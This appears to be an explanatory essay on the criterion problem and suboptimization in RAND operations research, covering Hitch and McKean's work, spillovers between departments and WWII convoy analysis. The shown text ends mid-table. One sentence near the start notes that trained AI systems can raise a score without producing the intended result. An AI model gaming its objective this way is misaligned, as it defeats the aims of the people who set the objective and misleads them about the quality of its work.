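# The Criterion Problem and Suboptimization: From RAND Operations Research to AI Objectives

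## Operations research and the choice of a criterion

Operations research uses scientific and mathematical methods to choose among ways of doing something. Governments first organized it on a large scale in the Second World War, when they had scientists study questions such as how many anti-aircraft guns a target needed or which formation bombers should fly. Every such analysis ranks the alternatives by some test, called the criterion, which is nearly always a substitute for what people want. For example, a commander wants to win the war, but the analyst has to use things that can be counted, such as destroyed factories and lost aircraft. The criterion problem is how to choose a test that ranks the alternatives as the real aim would, when nobody can measure that aim directly.

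The term comes from a small group of economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force in the early Cold War. Two of them, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, discussed the problem at length in a 1960 book, with bombers, missiles and budgets in mind. Engineers in artificial intelligence now face a version of the same problem when a system they trained to raise a score gets a high score without producing the result they wanted.

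### The parts of an analysis

Suppose a courier firm must choose one of three routes for its daily deliveries. It knows the following about each route (the figures are invented).

| Route | Time per round | Cost per week | Parcels lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 3 hours | $900 | 4 |
| City streets | 4 hours | $550 | 6 |
| Ring road | 4½ hours | $700 | 1 |

*An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) lists five elements that any analysis of this sort contains, and all five are present in the courier firm's choice of route. The objective is to get parcels to the firm's customers. The alternatives are the three routes. The costs are the resources each route uses, namely drivers' hours, fuel and tolls. The model is the set of equations that connects these elements, so that an analyst who knows the distances, the traffic, the wage rate and the rate of theft can predict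 a route's results before anyone drives it. The criterion is the rule that relates the objective to the costs and determines which route to choose.

In the table, the toll road is the fastest route, the city streets are the cheapest and the ring road loses the fewest parcels. Nobody disputes these facts, so better traffic data would not settle the choice. To pick a route, the firm has to decide how much each of these measures matters.

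The firm could try to combine two of the columns by putting a price on a lost parcel. At $30 a parcel, the city streets and the ring road come out equal, at $730 a week each. Below that price the city streets are better, and above it the ring road is. If a refund costs the firm $20, an accountant who counts only refunds will choose the city streets. But if customers who lose a parcel tend to take their business elsewhere, the true price of a loss may be closer to $200, which would make the ring road the better choice even though the accountant's arithmetic was correct.

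### Wartime analysts had a running operation

According to American Heritage, the wartime groups included physicists, astronomers, physiologists, zoologists, economists and people from other fields, and the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett told American officers that his side had tried every profession except lawyers. The US Army Air Force nevertheless hired a lawyer, the future Supreme Court justice John Marshall Harlan, as its first chief of operations research. The groups examined data from the most recent operations, worked out a theory that explained the data, and used the theory to predict what would happen in the next operations. They could then check the prediction against what happened. A courier firm can do much the same if it can try the ring road for a week and then count the parcels.

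Hitch's typical wartime problem was choosing a formation for B-17s attacking targets deep in Germany. The analysts had no say over the number of bombers, their bombs, their targets or the German defences. They could vary only the formation and perhaps the flight path, which with some simplification left two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. Hitch thought it obvious that the criterion should be to lose the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction. An alternative was to seek the most destruction for a given loss of aircraft. For an attack of the same scale, the two criteria are logically equivalent and lead to the same choice of formation.

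The criterion was obvious, though, only because somebody else had already decided what the bombing was for, a question historians still argue about. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, traces much of the disagreement over the Anglo-American bombing of Germany to writers' use of different measures. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith judged the campaign mainly by how long it took to bring down German war production, which fell only very late in the war. On other measures the bombing looks far more effective. Germany pulled its fighters back from other fronts, put a third of its war effort into air defence, and had run out of adequately trained pilots by the time the Allies landed in Normandy. An analyst choosing a formation in 1943 did not have to decide between these views, because losing fewer bombers for the same destruction would have been better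 on any of them.

### RAND had a future force and no combat results

After the war RAND's analysts took on larger questions, such as which bombers the Air Force should develop and what mixture of forces it should own. People began to call this work systems analysis. Fisher and Walker's *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation* defines it as the systematic comparison of alternative future courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. Hitch saw no sharp line between systems analysis and operations research, since both have the same five elements. The decisions now took effect further in the future, because RAND was advising on forces that would exist anywhere from two or three to fifteen years later.

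Nearly everything the wartime analyst could take as given becomes a variable at that distance. Hitch illustrated this with a new bomber, described crudely by its speed, range and altitude. The analyst must also consider the formation, the flight path, the number and location of bases, the targets, the bombs and the enemy's defences. Ten variables with only two values each give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations to compare. With four values each, there are more than a million. Faster computers help, but someone still has to find data for every case. So the analyst must cut the problem down by deciding which factors matter, and Hitch admitted that people mostly do this by "sheer judgment". He suspected that most failed analyses went wrong at this step.

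Uncertainty grows in the same way as a plan depends on more questions, such as whether allies will still lend their bases or whether the enemy will have interceptors that work at 60,000 feet. If an analyst makes a best guess on ten such questions, and each guess independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. A plan built on the single most likely future would therefore ignore other futures with a combined probability of more than 99 per cent.

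There was also no general rule for choosing between systems when one does best in some futures and another does best in the rest. Hitch's example was a bomber force that depends on overseas bases, which is excellent if the bases are available and very bad if they are not. An analyst who maximizes the average outcome may recommend it and risk a catastrophe. One rule from game theory, the mathematics of conflict between opponents, is to choose the system whose worst case is least bad, but Hitch thought this too cautious against any enemy who makes mistakes. He preferred to look for a better alternative, such as bombers that normally use the bases but can refuel in the air if the bases are unavailable. If there was none, the analyst could at least work out what insurance against disaster would cost and leave the decision to the Air Force.

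The courier firm would be in this position if it had to buy its vans for the next ten years today, without knowing fuel prices or where its customers would live, and with a rival who changed his plans in response. But the firm could learn from its accounts each year, while RAND could not count on such feedback. One objective Hitch listed was the probability of deterring a war, and a force that deters successfully never fights. The next month's losses might expose a wartime analyst's bad criterion, but a bad criterion for a 1960s bomber could go uncorrected for the whole life of the aircraft.

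### Project RAND and "military worth"

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND, short for "research and development", in December 1945. (RAND's *Our History* gives 1946, when work began.) General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the Air Forces' commander, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems in peacetime. The project began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) recounts that Douglas's managers feared that housing a privileged adviser to the Air Force would hurt the company's bids for aircraft contracts, and that the researchers disliked working in a firm built around its products. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation.

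From the start, RAND had an Evaluation of Military Worth Section. The idea of military worth came from Warren Weaver, a mathematician who had directed the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel, and he had taken much of it from L. B. C. Cunningham, a British ballistics instructor. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Cunningham had seen designers compare aircraft guns by accuracy, rate of fire and damage per round, and one gun would be better on one measure and worse on another. He argued that the outcome of combat was the only meaningful basis for calling one design superior, and he built a mathematical model of an exchange of fire to estimate it.

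Weaver's statisticians at Columbia University used the model to study whether a fighter that attacks a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre guns or four 20 mm guns. Experienced officers helped them set limits on the quantities that nobody knew exactly. The .50-calibre guns came out ahead under four of five assumptions about how easily the aircraft could be damaged, but the 20 mm guns had a 20 per cent advantage under the fifth. Weaver called the study inconclusive but valued it for identifying the information that would settle the question.

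By the end of the war, Weaver wanted to extend this reasoning to air warfare as a whole. In a final report he imagined a colonel choosing a new radar bombsight, who must weigh its accuracy against its weight, its development time, the training its users need and the enemy's fighters. Weaver then imagined a machine, a "Tactical-Strategic Computer", that would trace each choice to its effect on the mission. He knew the device was utopian, but argued that somebody would make the comparison anyway, "either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess".

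Such a comparison was meant to maximize "military worth". Watts reports that Weaver understood this as something like profit, the largest excess of return over cost. John Williams, the mathematician whom RAND hired on Weaver's recommendation to lead the section, hoped that mathematics could be the foundation for a science of warfare. Accounts differ on how much the two men expected. Hounshell describes an attempt at a complete science in which analysts could optimize the Air Force's performance as a whole. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes the more modest aim of keeping track of what follows from uncertain assumptions. What Hounshell quotes from Williams fits both accounts. Williams claimed only that science could handle the art of war "at least in part", but went on to suggest that RAND might treat the entire subject that way.

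Even the modest version led to disagreement about what to measure. At a planning meeting in December 1946, the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks urged the section to stay with things it could measure, such as the physical effects of weapons and the number available, because results would become less reliable as the analysis moved further from hard data. Olaf Helmer, a member of the section, wanted to study how people decide under uncertainty, in context. The group settled on something closer to Helmer's position, so its work came closer to the questions that mattered to the Air Force but relied less on things it knew how to measure.

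A deeper flaw in the comparison with profit was that military gains and costs have no common measure. As Hitch put it, "things just won't add". He pointed out that a business does have a common measure, more or less, so its criterion is simply to choose whatever leaves the largest surplus. The courier firm could put a dollar price on a lost parcel, even if it got the price wrong. An air force has no such price for a lost crew, and no accepted rate at which to exchange enemy aircraft shot down for a better chance of preventing war.

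### The economists

In September 1947 RAND gathered social scientists in New York to find out what they could contribute. The measurement of military worth came up repeatedly at the meeting, which RAND recorded verbatim in *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948). In 1948 RAND split the Military Worth Section into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. Williams kept mathematics and recruited Hitch, whom he had known at Oxford, to run economics. In the first half of 1949 economics accounted for only 6 per cent of RAND's research budget, compared with 29 per cent for missiles.

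The case for using economists was that other analysts had little training in measuring value. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who wrote the classic American manual of wartime operations research, had conceded that "measures of value are rather unfamiliar to the physical scientist". In a 1953 passage quoted in *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, Hitch went further, writing that economic theory was the only discipline he knew that had "made any attempt to explore the characteristics of operations criteria". As an economist, he had an interest in saying so, but economists did study how to divide scarce resources among competing uses. They had also long asked whether a choice that suits one part of an organization suits the whole, a question Hitch would treat under the name of suboptimization. The need for their help became plain after the Air Force rejected the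 recommendations of RAND's first large bomber study, finished in 1950. By 1955 Hitch was telling Air Force audiences that choosing a criterion is often the central problem in designing a systems analysis.

Hitch came from Missouri, went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and stayed to teach there. During the war he worked for the War Production Board and the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency of the time. He headed economics at RAND from 1948 to 1961, then served until 1965 as comptroller of the Pentagon, responsible for its budget. McKean earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, worked at RAND from 1951 to 1963, and later taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Virginia.

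Hitch and McKean were still at RAND when they published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), which treated military planning as an economic problem at three levels: how much a nation has to spend, what share of it should go to defence, and how efficiently the armed services use that share. *Time* magazine's profile "Brains Behind the Muscle" called the book a "brain-numbing tome". But according to Hounshell, it became the operating manual for the changes Robert McNamara made as Secretary of Defense under President Kennedy.

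Hitch and McKean wrote that "there is no all-purpose criterion", in a passage that Watts places at the head of his study. The right criterion depends on which alternatives are open, what the decision-maker must take as given, and even what it is feasible to measure. Someone therefore has to choose a criterion for each problem, and can choose a bad one even when the data, model and arithmetic are sound.

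## Hitch and McKean on criteria and suboptimization

RAND's economists developed their account of criteria over about ten years. The earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts knows of is *What Is the Best System?*, a RAND paper of January 1951 by the economist Armen Alchian and five colleagues. Hitch published an article on the subject in May 1953, and McKean expanded on it in a lecture that spring. Chapter 9 of Hitch and McKean's 1960 book is devoted to the problem.

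Alchian's group started from RAND's task of telling the Air Force which weapons and techniques to prefer. They argued that expert knowledge and long computations cannot identify the best system without a valid criterion, and that a logically faulty criterion will separate good systems from bad only by accident. The ideal criterion would be a function that gave the total value to society of every possible outcome, but nobody had such a function or knew how to derive it. The group therefore proposed to approximate it with two measurable functions, one for objectives, such as the number of Soviet targets a bombing campaign destroys, and one for costs, such as the dollars spent on the bombers.

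Both functions are incomplete. The political goals of a war are seldom numerical, so someone has to judge which military results serve them. A budget figure leaves out aircrew deaths and usually the value of the surviving bombers. The group accepted these gaps as long as the answers, as far as they went, were consistent with the ideal function. Hitch and McKean tried to explain what that consistency requires in much of their later writing on criteria.

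### What a criterion stands in for

In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) borrowed an example from the economist Frank Knight. An engineer rates a steam engine by the useful energy it delivers for the fuel it burns. Without the word "useful" the rating means nothing, because energy is conserved and every engine turns all its input into output of some kind, so someone has to decide which output counts. An engine that wastes a lot of fuel may still be the most profitable for a particular factory, so an engineer and a factory owner can disagree about which engine is efficient even when they agree on every measurement.

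In McKean's account, an individual ultimately wants to increase utility, a firm wants to increase profit, and a government wants to increase welfare. Ideally, an analyst would calculate the relevant total for each policy and pick the policy with the highest. In practice, the analyst has to use a more readily available "proximate" indicator, called the criterion, and hope that it moves with the total.

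McKean's running example was a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. If anyone could predict the profit from each method, the firm could rank them by that. Otherwise it might look for the method that brings in the most revenue for a given cost, or the one that delivers a given set of parts most cheaply. These are all reasonable measures, but a method can deliver parts cheaply and still lose the firm money.

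He also told his audience about a motorcycle policeman who ran a speed trap outside Chicago. A motorist tired of being caught had his car rebuilt to do 120 miles an hour. The next time the policeman was closing in on him, he accelerated out of sight. Bystanders found the policeman unconscious by a tree, next to his smashed motorcycle. When he came round, he explained that he had nearly caught the car when his motorcycle suddenly stopped, so he had got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his own speed by the gap between the two vehicles, which had worked well with ordinary cars but failed the first time a car outran him.

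McKean concluded that a researcher who uses the wrong criterion can correctly answer the wrong question. Hitch (1953) had warned in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that operations research might prove "worse than useless" to its new clients in government and industry unless its practitioners found ways to evaluate criteria and choose good ones.

McKean thought that choosing the criterion was usually the researcher's job. Most operations research is meant to identify the best option, which requires a criterion. Economists, by contrast, often set out the consequences of several policies and let the voters decide, just as a consumer magazine can describe three television sets and let the buyer choose. The client can help by describing his general aims, but the researcher still has to turn them into something he can calculate.

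### Why optimization is always incomplete

To optimize fully, an analyst would have to compare every possible use of the available resources, allow for every outside event that might affect them, and maximize the chooser's real utility function. McKean argued that operations research does none of these fully.

An analyst can compare only a few alternatives. If the machinery firm compares the railway with its own trucks but overlooks air freight, it may miss the best option. It may not be able to include every close substitute, because substitutes are not always easy to recognize. Anything a firm could buy competes for the same money, so McKean lists bookkeepers, overhead cranes, pianos and gumdrops as alternatives to one another to some degree.

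The analyst also has to assume that most of the world outside the problem will stay as it is or change in a few specified ways. The firm's managers might move the factory next year, or sales might grow quickly on the West Coast. Either change could make the railway better than the trucks, even if the analyst was right to find it worse at the time. He can work through some of these possibilities, but there are too many to cover them all.

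Even if the delivery analyst could consider every alternative and every possible event, his criterion would still be imperfect. McKean pointed out that "maximize profit" is itself unclear. Suppose that one policy brings larger profits this year and smaller ones next year than a second policy does, and that a third has higher expected profits in every year but carries a risk of enormous losses. Nobody can say which of them maximizes profit without knowing how the managers feel about risk and about waiting, and managers, like governments, have no written function that describes those preferences. Even if they did, the analyst could not confidently trace each delivery method's effect on sales and then on profit, so he would settle for a criterion he could handle, such as the cheapest way to provide 48-hour delivery.

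Therefore, nobody can show that partial optimization generally leads towards the real goal. McKean said that some partial optimizations are better than others and that some may give worse results than flipping coins.

### Choosing below the top of an organization

Suboptimization is a special kind of incomplete optimization. McKean defined it as choosing among a fairly narrow list of operations or uses of resources, at an administrative level below the highest. In this sense, the term is not a criticism. A delivery department that happens to find the best method for the whole firm has still suboptimized, because it chose at a lower level and from a narrow list.

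Large organizations cannot avoid suboptimization. In the US government, senior officials divide the budget among departments and broad programmes, and officials below them divide each share among projects and then among the operations within each project. Nobody at the top could compare all of those uses at once. Corporations delegate in the same way, down to the foreman who draws up the work schedule. McKean thought that even individuals suboptimize, deciding roughly how much to spend on food, clothing and housing and later buying shoes without reconsidering the rent.

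People at each lower level need their own test, and they tend to adopt one that is easy to calculate. A sales department may try to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, but it can raise that figure by dropping every customer who takes effort to persuade. A foreman may try to minimize the number of rejected parts, but he can do that by slowing down the work. The firm loses profit in both cases. McKean expected worse results in government, where an office might judge itself by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist, and usually has no equivalent of profit to reveal the loss.

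Economists had already developed a theory of this kind of conflict for firms and society. A factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal, while its neighbours pay higher laundry bills and perhaps higher doctors' bills. The factory's cost is therefore lower than society's, and it burns more coal than it would if it paid for all the effects. Hitch saw that a department relates to its firm as the factory does to its neighbours. Gains can spill over too. A firm that trains machinists benefits other employers when the machinists change jobs, so it may train too few.

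### When a department and its organization agree

McKean made this argument in words, but symbols show exactly what has to be true. Suppose a department must choose one option from a list. It ranks each option x by its own criterion, c(x), while the organization as a whole wants the highest U(x). The two rank the options alike if, for every pair of options x and y on the list,

c(x) > c(y) exactly when U(x) > U(y).

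The two quantities do not have to be equal or have the same units. In Hitch's wartime example, the number of bombers lost for a given amount of destruction is very different from winning the war, but among formations for the same raid, the one with the lowest losses was also the best for the war. A department that needs to choose only one option does not need c and U to agree fully, as long as the option with the highest c also has the highest U.

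Spillovers can break the agreement. Let c(x) now be the department's own net gain in dollars, and let s(x) be the net effect of its choice on the rest of the organization, positive for a gain and negative for a cost. Then

U(x) = c(x) + s(x).

If the department prefers x to y, the organization has the opposite preference whenever

s(y) − s(x) > c(x) − c(y).

The ranking reverses when y's advantage to everyone else is larger than x's advantage to the department. Even a small spillover can reverse it if the spillover differs between options that the department finds almost equally good, but a spillover that is the same for every option has no effect on the ranking, however large it is.

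By the same algebra, if s differs by no more than d dollars between any two options, a department that chooses by c alone will leave the organization at most d dollars below its best result. So to decide whether to trust a low-level criterion, an analyst needs only a rough idea of how much the options differ in their effects on other people, not full knowledge of U.

### The delivery department

McKean's lecture gives no figures for the machinery firm, so the table below uses invented ones, in thousands of dollars a year. The delivery department must get parts to every customer within 48 hours. It can use the railway, air freight, or trucks the firm already owns.

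| | Own trucks | Rail | Air freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery department's own costs | 300 | 340 | 420 |
| Extra value of the trucks to another department | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Net cost to other departments' operations | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| *Subtotal* | *365* | *340* | *420* |
| Profit lost through late or damaged parts | 70 | 120 | 5 |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **435** | **460** | **425** |

The department looks at the first row and chooses the trucks. It valued them there at what a dealer would pay, but they are worth 30 more a year to another department. McKean's rule was that a resource costs whatever the organization gives up by using it, so the trucks' original price is irrelevant. With the extra 30 included, they cost 330 and are still the cheapest option.

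The next row covers effects on other operations. Once the parts go by truck, the firm's other goods no longer fill whole railway cars, and the departments that ship those goods pay 45 more. The firm gets back 10 by painting advertisements on the trucks, leaving a net cost of 35. This brings the cost of the trucks to 365, so the railway is cheaper at 340. In the symbols above, the trucks had an advantage of 40 for the department and a disadvantage of 65 for everyone else.

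The remaining problem is the objective. McKean thought it dangerous to reduce an objective to a single variable such as delivery time, because customers also want reliable deliveries and parts that arrive in good condition. Suppose the railway often runs late in winter and handles machinery roughly, so the firm loses 120 in profit from customers who go elsewhere. With trucks it loses 70, and with air freight only 5. When these losses are included, air freight costs the firm the least, although the department ranked it last.

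Fixing one fault in a criterion can make the decision worse if another fault remains. A manager who corrected only for the costs inside the firm would have switched from trucks to rail, and the firm would have been 25 worse off than if he had left the department alone.

The corrections in the table follow the three checks that McKean recommended for any low-level criterion. The analyst should ask what the resources would be worth in other departments, how the choice affects the costs and gains of other operations, and whether the criterion as a whole is consistent with the organization's aims. McKean condensed these checks into the rule that the analyst should use the criterion top executives would use if they had to examine the problem themselves.

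The check for consistency is the hardest to carry out. McKean imagined oil companies looking for the cheapest way to store petroleum products. They would have to specify the products' condition after storage, and an expert could name a dozen or more variables, including gum content after two months or after six, sediment, colour and ash. If nobody can settle on one specification, the analyst can at least report the cheapest way to meet each of several. Top government executives may be no clearer about what they want. Hitch told Air Force audiences that neither the nation nor the Air Force had a clear and usable statement of its objectives.

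### Internal prices

These checks depend on somebody in the department caring about costs that other people pay. An organization can also charge the department for those costs. In 1953 the US Defense Department was running some of its activities like private businesses. McKean described how the Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that would otherwise have received them free. A unit that pays for its printing has a reason to ask whether it needs so much, because it could spend the money on something else.

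The idea has a basis in economic theory. Hitch's 1953 article relied on what he called a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. In a companion note, *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, the RAND economist Andrew Marshall (1953) proved the underlying theorem for a simple case and referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's work on welfare economics for a more general one. The standard result in that field is that if people all trade at the same prices, and their choices have no effects on others that the prices leave out, their separate decisions lead to an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. No central planner has to compare all the alternatives, because each person uses the prices to compare his own.

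McKean thought that internal prices work only if the prices, and the amounts of money users receive, bring the users' criteria close to the criteria used at the top of the organization. His example of success was the soldier's clothing allowance. A soldier who buys his own clothes from an allowance will take care of them, as the Defense Department wants. McKean expected that if the soldier also had to buy his rifle and hand grenades from that allowance, his choices would fit the department's aims rather poorly.

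Boots and grenades differ in who gets the benefit. A soldier who looks after his boots saves money and has dry feet, so most of the costs and gains of his decision fall on him. When he throws a grenade, he pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to the rest of his unit and to the army's plan. If he can keep the money he does not spend, he has a reason to throw too few grenades. To correct this, the army would have to pay him for the military value of each grenade, and nobody knows how to measure that value.

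The machinery firm would face the same limit. It could charge the delivery department the full value of the trucks and the extra rail freight, less the advertising. The department would then see a cost of 365 for the trucks and choose the railway on its own. But no other department can bill it for customers who quietly stop ordering, so the prices would lead it to the worst of the three methods.

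### Which decisions an analyst can separate

Suboptimization would be hopeless if every decision had large effects everywhere. Hitch believed that many problems can be separated from the rest, or "factored out", and that recognizing them is an art. He gave two examples from the Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers.

One question was whether to base the bombers in the United States or overseas. Hitch thought that an analyst could not treat this question separately, because the political value and vulnerability of overseas bases matter well beyond bomber operations. In the terms used above, s varies too much between the options. The other question was whether, given that part of the force would operate from the United States, to extend its range with bigger aircraft or with refuelling in the air. As far as he could see, that choice had no major consequences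 for air defence, other theatres or international politics. An analyst could therefore settle it with a lower-level criterion, the most target destruction for the budget available to strategic bombing.

A RAND study of air defence showed how too narrow a view can hide a worthwhile improvement. Air Defense Command estimated that the armament on certain interceptors gave each one a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it had intercepted. Experienced officers were pleased with that figure, which was much higher than anything achieved in the Second World War. RAND's analysts then counted the whole cost of buying and operating the interceptors and getting them into position to fire. That cost was so high that even the most lavish armament would scarcely have added to it. More armament could raise the chance of a kill by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's performance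 by about 5 per cent, which hardly mattered. Hitch was sure that some officers had worked this out without a study, but the doctrine did not change until RAND presented its analysis.

To find out whether a problem is separable, an analyst must look at least briefly at the level above it. Hitch thought this took much less work than solving the larger problem, because an analyst can recognize its general features without solving it. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), Hitch went somewhat further and argued that a systems analyst may often be unable to contribute at low levels unless he also contributes at high ones. He saw no essential difference between the levels, or between means and ends. For example, target destruction is an end for the bomber designer but a means for the general trying to win a war.

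### Why analysts choose criteria casually

In May 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman gave a talk on fallacies to the Operations Research Society of America. Hitch (1956) commented on the talk in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, agreeing that the most common fallacies occur in the choice of criteria and asking why there were so many of them.

Hitch's immediate answer was that analysts had no body of theory to guide them. The field's youth partly excused this, but he was disturbed that most practitioners did not seem to want such a theory. He suspected that they thought of value judgments as unscientific and therefore not quite respectable. Unlike a physicist, an operations researcher recommends policies, so he makes value judgments whether he discusses them or not. Hitch complained that the journals were full of articles on mathematical techniques and case studies in which analysts chose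 and reported their criterion casually.

Hitch described three habits analysts have when choosing criteria. Some take the first criterion that comes to mind and hurry on to the calculations. Others let the client choose, which Hitch, following Koopman, called "authorititis". He thought this was odd for scientists, who would never let a customer define the problem for them in their own field. In the third habit, "mechanitis", the analyst writes down every measure of gain and cost he can think of, combines them in various ways, and has a computer find the best option for each combination. The analyst may then take something like a majority vote among the results, as though all the criteria were equally good, or hand them all to the client, who ends up more confused and understands even less about what the choice implies.

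Hitch based these claims on his own experience rather than a survey of the journals, though he cited a recent study of airport parking lots whose conclusions depended on the criterion. He said it was hard to find a case where the conclusions did not, and that they depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, which analysts debated at length.

His attack on letting the client choose is compatible with his own earlier advice, although the two seem to conflict. In 1955 he had said that there is frequently no single right criterion, because decision-makers differ in their ultimate values and in their picture of the future. The analyst then has to report that system X is best for an Air Force that will do one thing and system Y for an Air Force that will do another. By that point the analyst has done the hard part, working out which system each aim implies. The general only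 has to choose between two aims that he understands, whereas the client of an analyst with "mechanitis" has to choose between computer results without knowing what aim any of them serves.

Hitch also thought that scientists and engineers were uncomfortable with money as a measure. They preferred man-hours or tons of steel, which feel more tangible, even when these did not suit the problem. He guessed that analysts made more mistakes by avoiding money where it was the best measure available than by using it where it was not. Money is an imperfect measure of economic resources, but it lets an analyst add labour to steel. He suspected that the American economy was more efficient than the American military partly because businesses measure both their efforts and their results in money. However, he considered money costs irrelevant in some military problems.

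### Whether the problem has a general solution

Hitch and McKean did offer an all-purpose criterion in one sense, because they accepted the largest surplus of gains over costs as the ideal even for military problems, where analysts can seldom calculate it. Watts reports that they dismissed attempts to define and maximize a single welfare function for national security as "completely impractical and sterile" and said analysts must break such problems into manageable pieces. The book has an appendix on the mathematics of using limited resources efficiently, but the methods in the appendix all assume that somebody has already solved the criterion problem.

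Chapter 9 is largely a list of errors an analyst can make. He may overlook the absolute size of a gain or cost, or fix it at the wrong size. He may neglect spillovers, or use the wrong concept of cost or gain. McKean's list had grown to eight errors by 1964 and included ignoring uncertainty, ignoring time, and using an "overdetermined" test. One such test is to look for the greatest gain at the lowest cost, which usually no option can satisfy because the cheapest option seldom achieves the most. Hitch said in 1955 that after eight years of work on criteria, RAND had found rules about what to avoid but few positive rules of general use.

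James Schlesinger, an economist who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, took up the question in two RAND papers of 1967. He wrote that nobody had yet devised adequate measures for most "higher-order problems", and that a substantial subjective element would remain even if the measures improved, because they rest on broad strategic criteria that involve political and psychological assessments, whether analysts admit it or not. His claim covers only higher-order problems, so it doesn't rule out a criterion that everyone can accept for a bomber formation or a delivery route.

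Watts goes further and argues that there is no general method for choosing criteria. His cases range from the war against German submarines to the use of gross domestic product to compare economies. Their criteria have little in common, and he concludes that each choice depends on the details of its situation. He admits that nobody may be able to prove the claim in anything like a mathematical sense. He also admits that he did not select his cases at random, but he thinks this does no harm because he needs only some cases with very different criteria.

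Watts's cases show that no single criterion fits every problem, as Hitch and McKean had said. They are weaker evidence that no general method exists, because one method can produce different criteria in different cases, just as a doctor can follow the same procedure with every patient and prescribe different drugs. McKean's rule, to use the criterion that top executives would use for that problem, is a general method, although it takes judgment to apply and fails when the executives do not know what they want. Watts's better argument is that there has been no progress for so long. Alchian's group admitted in 1951 that they could not derive a function for social value, and Watts finds that nobody has done so since. He compares the task to impossible problems such as trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can trisect every angle that way, and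 there is no such proof about criteria.

Hitch's position in 1956 does not depend on the answer to that question. He said that analysts do not know how to choose the best criterion, but that in many cases they know enough to tell the good ones from the very bad. Rejecting a criterion takes much less knowledge than constructing the ideal one. An analyst can reject a criterion as soon as he finds an option that scores very well on it but that everyone agrees would be a terrible choice. Hitch rejected a proposed criterion for the warships that screen a convoy from submarines, pointing out that the navy could probably get the best score by keeping all its ships in harbour.

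## Anti-submarine warfare in the Second World War

The warships in Hitch's example escorted convoys, which were groups of Allied merchant ships, to protect them from German submarines, or U-boats. From 1939 to 1945, the U-boats tried to cut Britain's supply line from North America. Scientists in Britain and the United States studied many parts of this campaign, and Morse and Kimball (1951) collected some of the results in *Methods of Operations Research*. Both men had worked in the US Navy's wartime operations research group. They wrote that in many cases, choosing the criterion solves much of the problem.

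### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious answer was to give the ships anti-aircraft guns and crews, and the British did this for some of them. But the guns were expensive and other units needed them, and a single gun with a hastily trained crew had very little chance of hitting an aircraft. The British argued for nearly a year over whether to install more. One side thought the guns were too ineffective to be worth the cost, and the other pointed out that they made the merchant crews feel safer.

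Analysts then found from reports of attacks that the gunners had shot down the enemy aircraft in only about 4 per cent of them. By that measure the guns were a waste, but their purpose was to protect the ships, so the analysts compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no guns or did not use them. Pilots under fire bombed much less accurately. *OR in the Atlantic*, an account of the study on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives the chance of losing the ship in a level bombing attack as 25 per cent without gunfire and 10 per cent with it. Morse and Kimball report similar results for dive-bombing. At these rates, firing the guns in 100 attacks would save about 15 ships and bring down about four aircraft.

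Surprise may explain some of the difference between 25 and 10 per cent, because a ship caught off guard is less likely to fire its guns and probably more likely to sink. Morse and Kimball warned that simple statistics from uncontrolled operations can lead to serious errors. Still, the analysts were now comparing what happened to the ships, which the count of aircraft did not measure.

Counting ships saved does not settle the matter if the analyst leaves out the cost. The Allies also fitted merchant ships with nets, hung from booms, to stop torpedoes. The nets could stop about 85 per cent of the Germans' electric torpedoes but only 20 per cent of their air-propelled ones. U-boats carried the two types in proportions of about 60 to 40, and a net covered about three-quarters of the ship, so the expected protection was

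0.75 × (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.44,

or 44 per cent. This seemed a strong argument for putting nets on every ship. By the time analysts had enough experience to review the programme, 590 ships had nets. U-boats had torpedoed 25 of those ships, and only ten of the 25 were known to have had their nets in use. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships with their cargoes. The nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes, even before maintenance, and they also slowed the ships down. The analysts recommended fitting no more.

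The 44 per cent figure would matter to a captain with a torpedo coming towards him, but officials deciding whether to buy nets also needed to know how few ships would ever face a torpedo.

### How large a convoy should be

In 1941 and 1942, U-boats attacking North Atlantic convoys sank about the same number of merchant ships per attack whether the convoy was large or small, so a large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. Five ships, for example, are 20 percent of a convoy of 25 but 10 percent of a convoy of 50. Morse and Kimball wrote that the correct criterion was the percentage lost of all the ships that crossed the ocean. An analyst who judged convoys by ships lost per attack might conclude that size made no difference.

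Large convoys would be no safer than small ones if U-boats attacked them much more often. Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, checked whether this happened using the records of 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below assumes that the convoys in the three groups averaged 20, 40 and 60 ships.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average sinkings per convoy | Approximate share of ships lost |
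|---|---|---|---|
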